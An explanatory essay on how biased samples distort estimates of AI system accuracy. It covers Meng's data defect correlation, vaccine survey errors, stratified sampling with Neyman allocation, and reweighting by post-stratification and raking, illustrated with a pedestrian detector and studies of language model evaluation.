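A road log records other roads than the city's. Often, though, a large non-random sample comes from the very population that it is meant to describe, and people expect its size to make up for its defects. An agency once asked the Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng whether to trust a survey of 5% of a population or administrative records that covered 80% of it. The answer, Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, starts from an exact expression for the error of a sample average:

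error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

The first factor, ρ, measures the quality of the data. Meng calls it the *data defect correlation*. For accuracy, it is the correlation, over the whole population, between whether the system gets a case right (1 if it does, 0 if not) and whether the sample includes that case (1 if it does, 0 if not). It is positive if cases the system gets right are more likely to enter the sample than cases it gets wrong.

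The second factor depends on the quantity of data, expressed as f, the share of the population that the sample covers. It is zero for a complete count and very large for a tiny sample. The third factor, σ, is the standard deviation of the values in the population, which for an accuracy a is √(a(1 − a)). Meng calls σ the difficulty of the problem. If the system got every case right, for example, one case would be enough to find its accuracy.

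The identity holds however the sample was chosen. The error of a sample average equals the covariance between the indicator and the value, divided by f. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and the indicator's standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing by f leaves three factors, which are the correlation, √((1 − f)/f) and the value's standard deviation.

In the detector example, suppose the city has 10 million encounters between cars and pedestrians in a year, and someone records 100,000 of them with the road log's mix of 90%, 8% and 2%. Then f is 0.01, the second factor is 9.95 and σ is 0.312. A correlation of only 0.023, which most people would consider negligible, is enough to produce the error of 0.0715.

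If the sample grows to a million encounters with the same mix, the second factor falls from 9.95 to 3, but the correlation rises from 0.023 to 0.076, so the error is still 0.0715. The error stays the same as the sample keeps growing, until it covers two thirds of the year's encounters. The sample then contains every encounter with a pedestrian in clear daylight, so any further cases have to come from the rain, and the error starts to fall.

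Random sampling works because it makes the correlation tiny. In a simple random sample from a population of size N, the square of ρ averages 1/(N − 1). With 10 million encounters, ρ is typically about 0.0003, roughly a seventieth of the correlation in the example. No other way of collecting data reliably keeps the correlation that small. Meng shows that for a given ρ, the error measured in standard errors of a random sample grows with the square root of N, so a correlation that would hardly matter in a small town can ruin an estimate for a whole country.

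Meng's main example supposes that all the late polls in the 2016 US presidential election together reached 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, and that support for Donald Trump was exactly 50%. If 0.95% of Trump's supporters answered and 1.05% of everyone else did, the polls would put Trump at 47.5%. The correlation between answering and supporting Trump is then −0.005, close to what Meng estimates from a large survey of that election, and the 2.3 million answers are about as accurate as 400 random ones. The usual formula gives a margin of error of 0.06 points for the 2.3 million answers, but about 5 points for 400 random ones. Meng uses the term "Big Data Paradox" for the way more data can make people more confident in a wrong estimate.

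Calculating ρ takes an outside benchmark, such as the election result, because every case in the sample has the same indicator.

A larger sample does help if it covers most of the population. Meng compares records that cover 80% of a population with a 1% survey that has a 60% response rate. The records give the better estimate as long as their ρ is less than about 26 times the survey's. If they covered 50%, the limit would be about 13 times. A test log seldom covers nearly that share of the cases a system will handle, and it can't include future cases.

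### Three surveys of vaccine uptake

The Covid-19 pandemic provided an unusually clear test, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted first vaccine doses while several surveys asked people whether they had received one. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) compared three surveys of American adults with the CDC's count from January to May 2021.

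| Survey | Responses | Error in mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | about 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | about 1,000 per round | 4.2 points |

The largest survey had the largest error and by far the narrowest intervals. In April, its estimate from 250,000 weekly responses was no more accurate than one from a random sample of fewer than 10 would have been. By May, the Household Pulse's effective sample size, measured the same way, was less than 1% of its actual size. The 95% intervals from Axios–Ipsos contained the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 rounds.

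The CDC's count also has errors. If it was off by 5% in either direction, the Facebook survey's error was between 14 and 20 points, which doesn't change the order.

The two large surveys selected people at random, but from incomplete lists. Facebook invited a random sample of its active users, and the Census Bureau invited a random sample of the households for which it had an email address or mobile number, about 81% of the total. Many of those invited didn't answer. Ipsos recruited its panel by post from a list of addresses and gave tablets to people without internet access.

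The Facebook survey adjusted its results for age and sex but not for education. In late March, 21% of its adjusted sample had no education beyond high school, compared with 39% of American adults, and people in that group were less likely to have had a vaccine. The missing adjustment explains only part of the error, because the Household Pulse adjusted for education and race and its estimate was still more than ten points too high in late May. Bradley and colleagues suspect that political allegiance and rural residence also contributed.

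A small sample does not guarantee quality. The researchers also looked at three other small to medium-sized online surveys, and two of them missed the CDC's figure as well. Axios–Ipsos worded its question differently from the two large surveys, which may explain some of the difference in their results.

A biased survey can also get comparisons wrong. Both large surveys overstated how fast uptake was rising, and in March they ranked the states poorly. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, agreement with the CDC's ranking was 0.31 for Facebook and 0.26 for the Household Pulse. By May agreement had risen to 0.78 and 0.74, even though the errors in the national figures had grown.

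### Choosing between two detectors

A buyer often cares less about a system's exact accuracy than about which system is better. If two systems are tested on the same cases, some of the bias cancels out in the difference between their accuracies, but not necessarily all of it. The remaining bias is the sum, over all conditions, of the weight difference qₖ − tₖ multiplied by the first system's lead in accuracy in that condition.

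Suppose that a competitor offers the city a second detector, which is slightly worse in clear daylight and much better in the rain.

| | Clear daylight | Rain | Rain at night | On the log's mix | On the city's mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First detector | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.962 | 0.8905 |
| Second detector | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.961 | 0.927 |

The second detector scores 0.1 points lower than the first on the log's mix of conditions, but 3.65 points higher on the city's. In the city, it would miss 73 of every 1,000 pedestrians, while the first would miss about 110. This advantage doesn't show up in the log's overall score because the detectors differ most in rain at night, which makes up 2% of the log's cases.

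A longer log makes the wrong choice look safer. After 1,000 cases, nobody would take a lead of 0.1 points seriously. With a million independent cases for each detector, the same lead would be more than three and a half standard errors, and a careful analyst would report that the first detector is significantly better, which is true on the log's mix. But the detectors' ranking reverses less than 3% of the way from the log's shares to the city's.

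Real systems can show the same pattern. In *LongTail-Swap*, the gap between the best and the worst language model was up to 3.8 times as wide on the rarest words as on the most frequent ones. A test of mainly frequent words therefore gives little weight to the words on which the models differ most.

This reversal cannot happen when one system is more accurate in every condition. Its overall lead on any shared mix is a weighted average of its leads in each condition, which are all positive, so it stays ahead whatever the weights are. A tester who wants only a ranking should therefore check whether one system leads in every condition before debating the target mix.

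That guarantee holds for accuracy but not for every measure. Movahhedrad and colleagues studied AUROC, which in their experiment is the chance that a method gives a higher uncertainty score to a randomly chosen wrong answer than to a randomly chosen right one. They compared 35 methods of predicting when a language model's answers are wrong, using 11,019 answers from four question-answering tasks. In the half of the data held out for confirmation, there were 239 pairs in which one method beat the other on all four tasks. For 66 of these pairs, they found a way of mixing the tasks that made the winning method lose.

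This can happen because AUROC also compares a wrong answer in one task with a right answer in another, so a method's AUROC is affected if its scores run higher in some tasks than in others. When the researchers adjusted the scores to have similar distributions in every task, all 66 reversals disappeared. The reversals also depended heavily on how answers were marked as right or wrong. Of 62 reversals found in the first half of the data, only 13 recurred in the second half under all three ways of marking.

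### Simpson's paradox

Developers often test their systems on their own data, so the mix of conditions also differs between systems. Suppose a third detector is one point less accurate than the first in every condition, scoring 0.97 in clear daylight, 0.84 in rain and 0.59 in rain at night. Its maker tests it on a log with the easy mix and reports 0.952. The first company tests its detector in the city and reports 0.8905. The third detector appears to be 6.15 points better, but it would score 0.8805 in the city, one point below the first.

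This is Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship seen in the combined data reverses or disappears within the subgroups. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models avoid statistical mistakes, includes a medical example in which a drug seems to help patients overall but harms them in every age group. An accuracy comparison can fully reverse in this way only if the two systems are tested on different mixes of conditions. The second detector was tested on the same log as the first and really was worse in one condition, so its case is not an example of the paradox.

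*Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) reports a milder case, in which an effect disappeared from the combined results without reversing. The study tested whether training a language model to be less biased about one personal attribute makes it more biased about others. There was no sign of harm across all contexts combined, but results became significantly worse for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability in ambiguous contexts.

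In logs of ordinary use, people choose their own models, so each model gets a different mix of users and tasks. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, give the example of a reader who likes concise prose, picks a model known for it and then rates its summaries highly. A programmer may use a particular assistant for difficult code, where any assistant would often fail. If the logs don't record such preferences, nobody can sort the results by them.

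They prove that, under certain assumptions, you can recover how good each model is from a small experiment that assigns models at random, as long as you can also rerun each model on stored inputs. The log isn't needed for this and can't make the comparison valid, though it can make the estimate more precise.

In one of their tests, Jin and Syrgkanis took 20 models' summaries of news articles and simulated both a log, in which different types of user favoured different models, and a small randomised experiment. They used these data to recommend the best model for each article, then measured how far the recommended summary's quality fell short of the best available, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average shortfall was 0.0128 with 2,000 logged cases and 0.0123 with 20,000. Using randomised cases and no log, it was 0.0170 with 20 cases and 0.0121 with 200. The biased log was thus more useful than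 a very small experiment, but 200 randomised cases did slightly better than even the longer log. The differences are small, and Jin and Syrgkanis stress that no method was best throughout.

### What a longer log is good for

More cases do improve the estimate of accuracy within each condition, and both remedies for the bias depend on those estimates. The improvement matters most for rare conditions. As the log grows from 1,000 cases to 100,000, the number from rainy nights rises from about 20 to about 2,000, and the standard error of the accuracy estimate for that condition falls from 0.11 to 0.011. The company can then use the more precise estimate to reweight the results.

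Running more tests is a slow way to collect cases in the rain at night. Measuring accuracy in those conditions to within five percentage points takes about 370 cases, and the company has to log more than 18,000 pedestrians to find that many. With stratified sampling, testers could set out to collect 370 from the start.

The extra cases help only if those within a condition are typical of it. In March 2021, the Facebook and Household Pulse surveys both had plenty of responses from each state, but from the wrong mix of people, and their state estimates were on average 16 and 9 points above the CDC's, respectively. Large surveys are still attractive partly because they allow estimates for small groups, and Bradley and colleagues concede that 1,000 responses may be too few to compare 50 states.

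A longer log does not help with a condition that never occurs in it. If the company's cars drive only where it never snows, their log will contain no pedestrians in snow, whether it holds 1,000 cases or a million.

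## Designing a stratified test

A tester who can still choose the cases can avoid the bias by *stratified sampling*, which means dividing the cases into groups called *strata* and drawing a chosen number at random from each. For a figure about the city, the natural strata are the three conditions. The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the strata before testing. Each case must belong to exactly one stratum, and the tester must be able to tell which one without knowing whether the detector gets the case right.
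2. Choose the number of tests for each stratum. This division of the tests is the *allocation*.
3. Draw that number of cases at random within each stratum.
4. Compute the accuracy in each stratum.
5. Multiply each accuracy by the stratum's share of the target mix and add up the results.

Suppose the company tests 340 pedestrians in clear daylight, 362 in rain and 298 in rain at night, and the detector reports 333, 308 and 179 of them. The accuracies are 0.979, 0.851 and 0.601, so the estimate for the city is

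0.60 × 0.979 + 0.25 × 0.851 + 0.15 × 0.601 = 0.890.

The same results give a naive accuracy of 820/1,000 = 0.82, because nearly a third of the tests took place in rain at night. Skipping the last step therefore replaces the original bias with a new one.

### Why any allocation is unbiased

A case drawn at random from condition k has a probability aₖ of being one that the detector gets right. Among nₖ such cases, the expected number of right answers is nₖaₖ, and dividing by nₖ gives aₖ. The observed accuracy in each condition, written âₖ, is therefore correct on average. Since the target mix is fixed, the expected value of the combined estimate is

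t₁a₁ + t₂a₂ + t₃a₃ + …,

which is the target accuracy. The numbers nₖ have dropped out, so the allocation can't cause bias.

*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves the same result for a fixed pool of questions from which testers draw without replacement. The proof assumes that testers draw at least one question from every stratum, that every question in a stratum has the same chance of selection (otherwise each question needs its own weight), and that nobody changes the allocation after seeing results.

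The allocation does affect the random error. Draws in different strata are independent, so their variances add up, each multiplied by the square of its weight:

variance = t₁²a₁(1 − a₁)/n₁ + t₂²a₂(1 − a₂)/n₂ + t₃²a₃(1 − a₃)/n₃ + …

Kumar and Raj derive this formula for classifiers in *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016). To estimate the variance from the results, they use the observed accuracies and divide by nₖ − 1 instead of nₖ, so each stratum needs at least two tests. For the 1,000 tests above, the standard error is 0.0078 and the 95% interval runs from 0.875 to 0.906.

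### Dividing 1,000 tests among three conditions

*Proportional allocation* divides the tests among strata according to their shares of the target mix, and *equal allocation* gives every stratum the same number of tests. *Neyman allocation* makes the number of tests in each stratum proportional to its share multiplied by the standard deviation of the results within it. Neyman (1934) showed in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* that this gives the smallest variance.

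When each answer is either right or wrong, the standard deviation is √(aₖ(1 − aₖ)). It is zero if the system gets everything right or everything wrong, and highest, at 0.5, when it gets half right. For the detector it is 0.14 in clear daylight, 0.36 in rain and 0.49 in rain at night. Multiplying these by the city's shares gives 0.084, 0.089 and 0.073, and dividing the tests in those proportions gives the 340, 362 and 298 used above.

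| Allocation | Clear daylight | Rain | Rain at night | Standard error for the city | 95% margin for rain at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (simple random sample of the city) | about 600 | about 250 | about 150 | 0.0099 | ±7.8 points |
| Proportional | 600 | 250 | 150 | 0.0089 | ±7.8 points |
| Neyman | 340 | 362 | 298 | 0.0078 | ±5.6 points |
| Equal | 333 | 333 | 334 | 0.0078 | ±5.3 points |

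A simple random sample of the city would need about 1,600 pedestrians to match the precision of Neyman allocation with 1,000.

One way to see why Neyman allocation is best is to hand out the tests one at a time. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, show that one more test in a stratum that already has nₖ lowers the variance by

tₖ²aₖ(1 − aₖ)/(nₖ(nₖ + 1)).

Giving each new test to the stratum where it would reduce the variance most produces the best possible allocation for any total number of tests. Under proportional allocation, an extra test in rain at night would lower the variance about 12 times as much as one in clear daylight, so moving tests from clear daylight to rain at night improves the estimate until the two reductions are equal. If a test in one condition costs four times as much as in the others, that condition should get half as many tests, relative to the others,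 as it would if costs were equal.

Equal allocation does almost as well as Neyman allocation here because the city's most common condition also has the least variable results, so the three products of share and standard deviation happen to be similar. If the target were the mix of conditions on the company's own roads, equal allocation would give a standard error of 0.0071, compared with 0.0060 for a simple random sample and 0.0057 for proportional allocation. It would do worse because most of the tests would go to conditions that hardly affect the overall estimate.

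With proportional allocation, the naive accuracy is already the right estimate, so there is no risk of forgetting to apply weights. Unlike Neyman allocation, proportional allocation also doesn't require an estimate of how much results vary in each stratum. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that it minimises an upper limit on the error that holds whatever the accuracies are, while Neyman allocation minimises the variance itself.

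### Neyman's argument

Neyman criticised the practice of picking a sample by hand to resemble the population. Two Italian statisticians, Gini and Galvani, needed to keep about 15% of the returns from the 1921 census before the rest were destroyed, and they deliberately selected 29 of the country's 214 districts. Neyman thought it would have been enough to treat the 214 districts as strata and draw communes at random from the 40 or so in each.

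The same paper recommends many small units over a few large ones, for example 3,000 small draws instead of 30 big ones. For the detector, it is likewise safer to draw the 298 pedestrians in the rain at night individually from many nights, because cases from one evening are rarely independent.

Parts of the method predate Neyman's paper. According to the historical review *Sample survey theory and methods*, Bowley described stratified sampling with proportional allocation in 1926, and Tchuprow derived Neyman's formula in 1923, in a paper that statisticians discovered only after Neyman's appeared.

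Neyman called Bowley's proportional rule "just the best that one could advise in the most general case". He did not recommend the optimal allocation for every survey, because a wrong adjustment can make the variance larger than it would be under proportional allocation, and one sample is often used to answer several questions whose results vary in different ways. A test set used for many AI systems raises a similar problem, because the best allocation for one system may not suit another.

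### When each condition needs its own figure

If a requirement applies to every condition separately, each condition needs enough tests to support its own estimate, however small its share of the target mix. For a 95% margin of m, the number is

nₖ = 1.96² × aₖ(1 − aₖ)/m².

Estimating accuracy to within five percentage points takes about 196 tests in rain and 369 in rain at night. If the accuracy is unknown, 385 tests are enough, because aₖ(1 − aₖ) is never more than a quarter. Estimating it to within three points takes up to 1,068 tests. These numbers apply to each condition, so testing ten conditions to within five points could take 3,850 tests.

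The formula gives only 30 tests for clear daylight, but it is unreliable when a system is nearly always right. In 30 tests the detector would usually miss one pedestrian or none. Lane's rule of thumb requires about ten misses, which would take about 500 tests.

Equal numbers of tests per condition are a sensible default for this purpose when the accuracies are unknown. They also suit comparisons between conditions, because a comparison can't be more precise than the less precise of its two estimates. Precision still varies between conditions, though. With 333 or 334 tests in each, the detector's margins of error are 1.5 percentage points in clear daylight, 3.8 in rain and 5.3 in rain at night.

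### Removing bias and reducing variance

People stratify to remove sampling bias or to make an estimate more precise, and achieving one does not imply achieving the other. If the company can draw pedestrians at random from the city, there is no sampling bias to remove, so stratifying by condition only lowers the standard error, from 0.0099 to 0.0089 or 0.0078. If the company can use only recordings from its current roads, stratifying by condition and applying the city's weights removes a bias of 7.15 points, provided that the cases within each condition are typical of the city's.

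A tester who wants only to reduce the variance can use any strata, not just conditions, that separate cases the system probably gets right from cases it probably gets wrong. Kumar and Raj point out that if the system got every case in one group right and every case in another wrong, one test per group would be enough.

Many systems report a confidence with each answer, which makes such groups easy to form. But if the company sorts its road log by the detector's confidence and weights each group by its share of the log, it will get a very precise estimate of 0.962 that is still wrong for the city.

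The company could combine the two uses by dividing each condition further into cases with high and low confidence. It would need to know how common each group is within each condition in the city. It could estimate this from unlabelled city recordings, since the detector produces its confidence without anyone marking where the pedestrians are.

### Strata formed from predicted correctness

Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) systematically compared evaluation methods for vision models in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*. They estimated the accuracy of a CLIP image classifier on many public datasets, using labels for only a small part of each. They drew each sample from the same dataset on which they were estimating accuracy, so their aim was to reduce variance rather than correct bias.

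For each image, they predicted the probability that the classifier was right, using either the classifier's own confidence or that of a larger and more accurate CLIP model. A clustering algorithm then grouped images with similar predictions into ten strata. These strata worked better than strata of images that the model represented similarly, and the larger model's predictions worked better than the classifier's own.

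With the larger model's predictions, stratified sampling needed about a tenth as many labels as simple random sampling to reach the same precision on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of everyday objects, and about a fifth as many on a set of car photographs. It saved no labels on a third dataset, Dmlab Frames, because the predictions were much the same for right and wrong answers.

Splitting the variance of a simple random sample into two parts makes the range easier to understand. One part comes from variation in results within strata, and the other from differences in accuracy between strata. Proportional allocation removes only the second. For the detector, the total is 0.0975, of which 0.0796 lies within conditions and 0.0179 between them, so proportional allocation reduces the variance by only 18%. A tenfold gain requires strata in which nearly all the answers are right or nearly all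 are wrong.

Since proportional allocation only removes variance, it is practically never worse than simple random sampling, and it was not worse in the experiments. Neyman allocation was sometimes worse because it needs the standard deviation in each stratum, which Fogliato and colleagues had to calculate from the predicted accuracies. On Pascal VOC 2007, a set of photographs of common objects, the predictions for one stratum were nearly certain but its results varied considerably, so it received too few labels. On the car photographs, the model made few errors where the predictions were confident, and moving labels to other strata gave a large gain.

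The same mistake would make the test of the detector less precise. Suppose the company believes that the detector finds 99% of pedestrians in the rain at night, when it finds only 60%. Neyman allocation would then assign about 79 tests to that condition instead of 298. The standard error would be 0.0100, slightly higher than without stratification. The estimate would still be unbiased, because the mistaken belief affects only the allocation.

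Fogliato and colleagues calibrated the larger model's predictions, so that about 80% of answers were correct in cases with a predicted accuracy of 80%. With these calibrated predictions, Neyman allocation was at least as good as simple random sampling throughout. The researchers advise testers always to stratify with proportional allocation, and to consider Neyman allocation only when the predictions are well calibrated.

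### Language models

Work on language models in 2026 supports this advice, although most of the gains are smaller. Liu, Liu and colleagues had a small model answer each question ten times and used the disagreement among its answers to predict how a larger model would do. They sorted the questions into five strata by this disagreement and estimated the spread in each from the consistency of the answers. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of part of MMLU, proportional allocation had 91.4% of the mean squared error of simple random sampling, equal allocation had 90.9%, and their approximate Neyman allocation had 83.7%. Exact Neyman allocation, which requires knowing all the answers in advance, had 82.8%.

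Across four benchmarks, the method saved 15% to 28% of the labels, which is worthwhile when experts do the grading but far from a tenfold reduction. These averages are fairly noisy. With 100 labels, the approximation had a lower error than the exact version (80.7% against 85.7%), probably by chance.

Their rule adds 0.75 to every estimated standard deviation, which itself cannot exceed 0.5. So no stratum gets more than about 1.7 times as many labels as another of the same size, apart from rounding. This keeps the allocation fairly close to proportional and limits the damage from a bad estimate.

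*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) studies 19 systems that answer questions and cite evidence, where people had judged whether the evidence supported each answer. All 1,000 answers from each system had an automatic score, and the test could use 250 of the human judgements. With ten strata based on the score and proportional allocation, the mean squared error for most systems was between a third and two thirds of that from simple random sampling.

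Switching to Neyman allocation, with the spread calculated from the automatic scores, improved the estimates for 13 of the 19 systems and worsened them for six. The change in mean squared error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. For the system with the largest reduction, results in the five lowest-scoring strata did not vary, so labels there were wasted. For the system with the largest increase, the scores in the top stratum were almost 1, so the allocation cut its labels from 25 to five, but people accepted only 77% of the answers there.

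Overconfidence was again the main danger. Making the scores more extreme increased the error in 26 of 27 set-ups, and making them less extreme reduced it in 20. Liu, Zou and colleagues recommend starting with proportional allocation. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) also recommends this, and found only modest further gains from optimal allocation in two applications, even when the allocation used the true spreads.

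The gains from Neyman allocation are modest partly because the standard deviation often differs less between strata than the accuracy does. A system that is right 50% of the time in one condition and 80% in another has standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.4. The gains are large only if the system is almost always right, or almost always wrong, in some strata and not in others.

More strata usually help under proportional allocation, but a small labeling budget limits how many are useful. In one dataset with four groups of tasks and a budget of 100 labels, Liu, Zou and colleagues found that using ten strata per group left 30 of the 40 strata with only two labels each. Five strata per group gave a smaller error.

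### Estimating the spread first

A tester can also measure the spread in a pilot test. Kumar and Raj note that a small pilot gives poor estimates, while a large one uses up most of the budget before the tester can apply the better allocation.

In ten pilot tests in clear daylight, the detector would have an 82% chance of getting every one right. A tester who then estimated the spread there as zero would run no more daylight tests, and that condition alone would contribute a standard error of 0.027, more than three times the total standard error under Neyman allocation. Morikawa and colleagues saw such failures in their simulations, where allocation rules that relied on a small pilot sometimes had more than ten times the error of the best allocation.

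One method updates its estimates after every test. Before choosing the next stratum, it randomly draws a plausible spread for each one from the range that fits the results so far. The range is wide for a stratum with few tests, so the method will sometimes draw a high value for that stratum and test it again. On a set of online comments, with strata based on a model's confidence, its mean squared error was 7% to 14% lower than with equal allocation. Giving every stratum the same number of tests therefore provides much of the benefit without estimating the spread.

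Choosing the allocation from pilot results can also reintroduce a little bias if the final estimate includes the pilot. If the detector happens to miss nobody in the pilot for rain, that condition gets few further tests, so its estimated accuracy tends to stay too high. If the detector happens to miss many people, rain gets more tests, which tend to correct the low estimate. The final estimate is therefore slightly too high on average. In experiments by Liu, Zou and colleagues, 95% intervals that included the pilot labels in the usual way contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

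Older results avoid both problems, and they don't need to be precise. Based on the about 20 rainy-night cases in the log's first 1,000, the accuracy could be anywhere between 0.39 and 0.81, but the standard deviation over that whole range is between 0.39 and 0.50, which is precise enough for choosing an allocation.

### Combinatorial test suites

Software testers often choose cases by coverage instead. Combinatorial testing, which Wiesbrock compared with rough probability models, aims to include every combination of any two features, or any three or four. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) describes a covering array as the smallest list of tests that does this. It cites studies in which testing combinations of two to four inputs found over 90% of software failures.

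Take three features with two values each: a dry or wet road, an adult or a child, and someone alone or in a group. There are eight full combinations, but four tests cover every pair of values:

| Test | Road | Pedestrian | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry | Adult | Alone |
| 2 | Dry | Child | In a group |
| 3 | Wet | Adult | In a group |
| 4 | Wet | Child | Alone |

Half of these tests involve a child, regardless of what share of the city's pedestrians are children, so the detector's pass rate is not an estimate of its accuracy in the city. Weighting the results to match the city afterwards doesn't solve the problem, because four of the eight combinations have no tests.

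The measures behind such suites exclude, by design, how often each combination occurs. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) notes that the method is based on set theory, whereas machine learning traditionally uses probability, and that coverage is the proportion of valid combinations that appear in a set. A combination therefore counts the same whether it appears once or 10,000 times. Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2022), from NIST and other institutions, extended the measures to include frequency.

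*Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (Wiesbrock and Großmann, 2024) requires a test set to be complete, representative and large enough for statistical conclusions. Covering every combination of test conditions helps only with completeness.

Shortening a benchmark by removing similar questions can also shift its mix of subjects. In *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs*, Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues (2026) reduced 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, to 281 that were as different from one another as possible. The share of mathematics fell from 12.5% to 6.4%, and biology rose from 5.9% to 11.7%. Across the benchmarks they studied, mild pruning hardly changed the ranking of models, but accuracy on the shorter set is still measured on a different mix of subjects.

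Coverage is still valuable for finding faults, as opposed to estimating how often they occur. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) gave a language model 5,694 prompts designed to elicit unsafe answers. The share of unsafe answers was 7.50% with five answers per prompt and 7.54% with 150, but the number of prompts that produced at least one unsafe answer rose from 771 to 1,554. Five answers per prompt were enough to estimate the rate on those prompts, but missed about half of the prompts that could produce an unsafe answer.

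## Reweighting results that have already been collected

Someone who inherits a finished test can't choose how many cases to take from each condition. But if the records show the condition of every case, they can still remove the sampling bias by letting some results count for more than others. Survey statisticians call this *post-stratification*, because they divide the cases into strata only after collecting them. Each result from condition k gets the weight

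weight = tₖ/qₖ,

which is the share the condition should have divided by the share it has in the test. The reweighted accuracy is the total weight of the right answers divided by the total weight of all the cases. For 1,000 cases from the pedestrian detector's log and the city's mix, the calculation looks like this:

| Condition | Cases | Right answers | Weight | Weighted cases | Weighted right answers |
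|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 900 | 882 | 0.667 | 600 | 588 |
| Rain | 80 | 68 | 3.125 | 250 | 212.5 |
| Rain at night | 20 | 12 | 7.5 | 150 | 90 |
| Total | 1,000 | 962 | | 1,000 | 890.5 |

The result is 890.5/1,000 = 0.8905, which matches the target accuracy exactly because the table uses the detector's expected number of correct cases in each condition. An estimate from a real log would fall somewhat above or below 0.8905, but with no bias in either direction.

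The weighted total is the same sum as in the last step of a stratified test, t₁â₁ + t₂â₂ + t₃â₃, except that nobody chose the sample sizes of 900, 80 and 20. The weights depend only on the two mixes, so the company can use them for any system it runs on the same log. For the competitor's detector, which was slightly less accurate on the log's mix, the weighted total is 0.927.

In *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) used post-stratification to correct a test of language models. They had a model rewrite benchmark questions in the styles of 1,200 invented characters, and discarded any version that no longer contained the information needed for the answer. Hard questions may fail that check more often than easy ones, which would make the test easier. They therefore sorted the original questions into ten groups by how well the tested models did on them, and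 weighted the surviving questions to restore the original balance of difficulty.

### What the correction costs

The variance formula for stratified tests still applies, with the observed counts replacing the chosen ones. For the 1,000 logged cases, it gives a standard error of 0.019, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.852 to 0.929. The naive accuracy had a standard error of only 0.006, but its interval was far from the correct value.

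About 72% of the estimate's variance comes from the 20 cases in the rain at night. Each counts as 7.5 cases, so one more miss there lowers the estimate by 0.75 percentage points, compared with 0.07 for one more miss in clear daylight. A test of 1,000 cases drawn in the city's proportions has a standard error of 0.0089. The company would need a log about 4.7 times as long to match that standard error.

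Unlike the naive accuracy, the reweighted accuracy keeps improving as the log grows. With 100,000 cases, its standard error is 0.0019, about the same as for a random sample of 26,000 pedestrians from the city. Without the weights, the same log gave an estimate only as good as one from a random sample of 19.

In a log of fewer than about 70 cases, the naive accuracy has a smaller typical error than the reweighted accuracy, because the random error the weights add is larger than the bias they remove. A log of about 70 cases also has about a one-in-four chance of containing no pedestrian in the rain at night, which leaves no results to weight for that condition.

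Reweighting also makes comparisons between systems less certain. If each of the two detectors had its own log of 1,000 cases, the difference between their reweighted accuracies would have a standard error of about 2.5 points. The second detector's true lead in the city is 3.65 points, less than one and a half standard errors. With 10,000 cases each, the lead would be about four and a half standard errors. Running both detectors on the same log usually reduces this standard error, because they tend to miss some of the same pedestrians.

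### Kish's effective sample size

A common summary of how much precision the weights cost is an effective sample size named after the survey statistician Leslie Kish:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)²/(sum of the squared weights).

If all weights are equal, the effective sample size is the number of cases. In the example, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares add up to 400 + 781 + 1,125 = 2,306, so the effective sample size is 1,000²/2,306, or about 434.

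That number considerably overstates the log's precision. The reweighted log gives an estimate as precise as one from 258 pedestrians chosen at random from the city, or from 211 chosen to match the city's mix of conditions exactly. Kish's formula gives a higher number because it assumes that results vary equally in every condition. If each result has the same variance σ², the variance of the weighted average is σ² times the sum of the squared weights, divided by the square of the sum of the weights. Setting this equal to σ²/n, the variance of an unweighted average of n results, and solving for n gives the formula. But the detector's results have a variance of 0.02 in clear daylight, 0.13 in rain and 0.24 in rain at night, and the largest weights fall on the results that vary most.

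The formula can also understate how precise a reweighted estimate is. Suppose the company had 1,000 cases in the city's mix and wanted to estimate the detector's accuracy on its present roads. The weights would be 1.5 for clear daylight, 0.32 for rain and 0.13 for rain at night, and Kish's formula would give an effective sample size of 726. But the estimate would be as precise as one from about 1,200 random cases from the company's roads, because the extra weight goes to clear daylight, where the detector is nearly always right.

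Kish's figure is still useful before anyone has graded the cases, because it can be calculated from the weights alone. A company can use it to judge whether an old log is worth labelling. Once the cases are graded, the standard error should be calculated from the accuracies observed in each condition.

### Raking

Calculating the weights above requires knowing how common each condition is in the city. Often the available statistics give only separate totals, such as how many pedestrians are out in the wet and how many are children, but not how many are children out in the wet. *Raking* adjusts the weights to match one set of totals, then the next, and repeats this until the weights match all of them.

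Suppose the city knows that 40% of its cases are wet and 20% involve children. In the company's log, each share is 10%. The table combines the two rainy conditions for brevity, but a real correction should keep them separate.

| Group | Cases in the log | After matching the weather | After matching age as well | Final weighted cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, dry | 805 | 537 | 468 | 451 |
| Children, dry | 95 | 63 | 152 | 149 |
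| Adults, wet | 95 | 380 | 332 | 349 |
| Children, wet | 5 | 20 | 48 | 51 |

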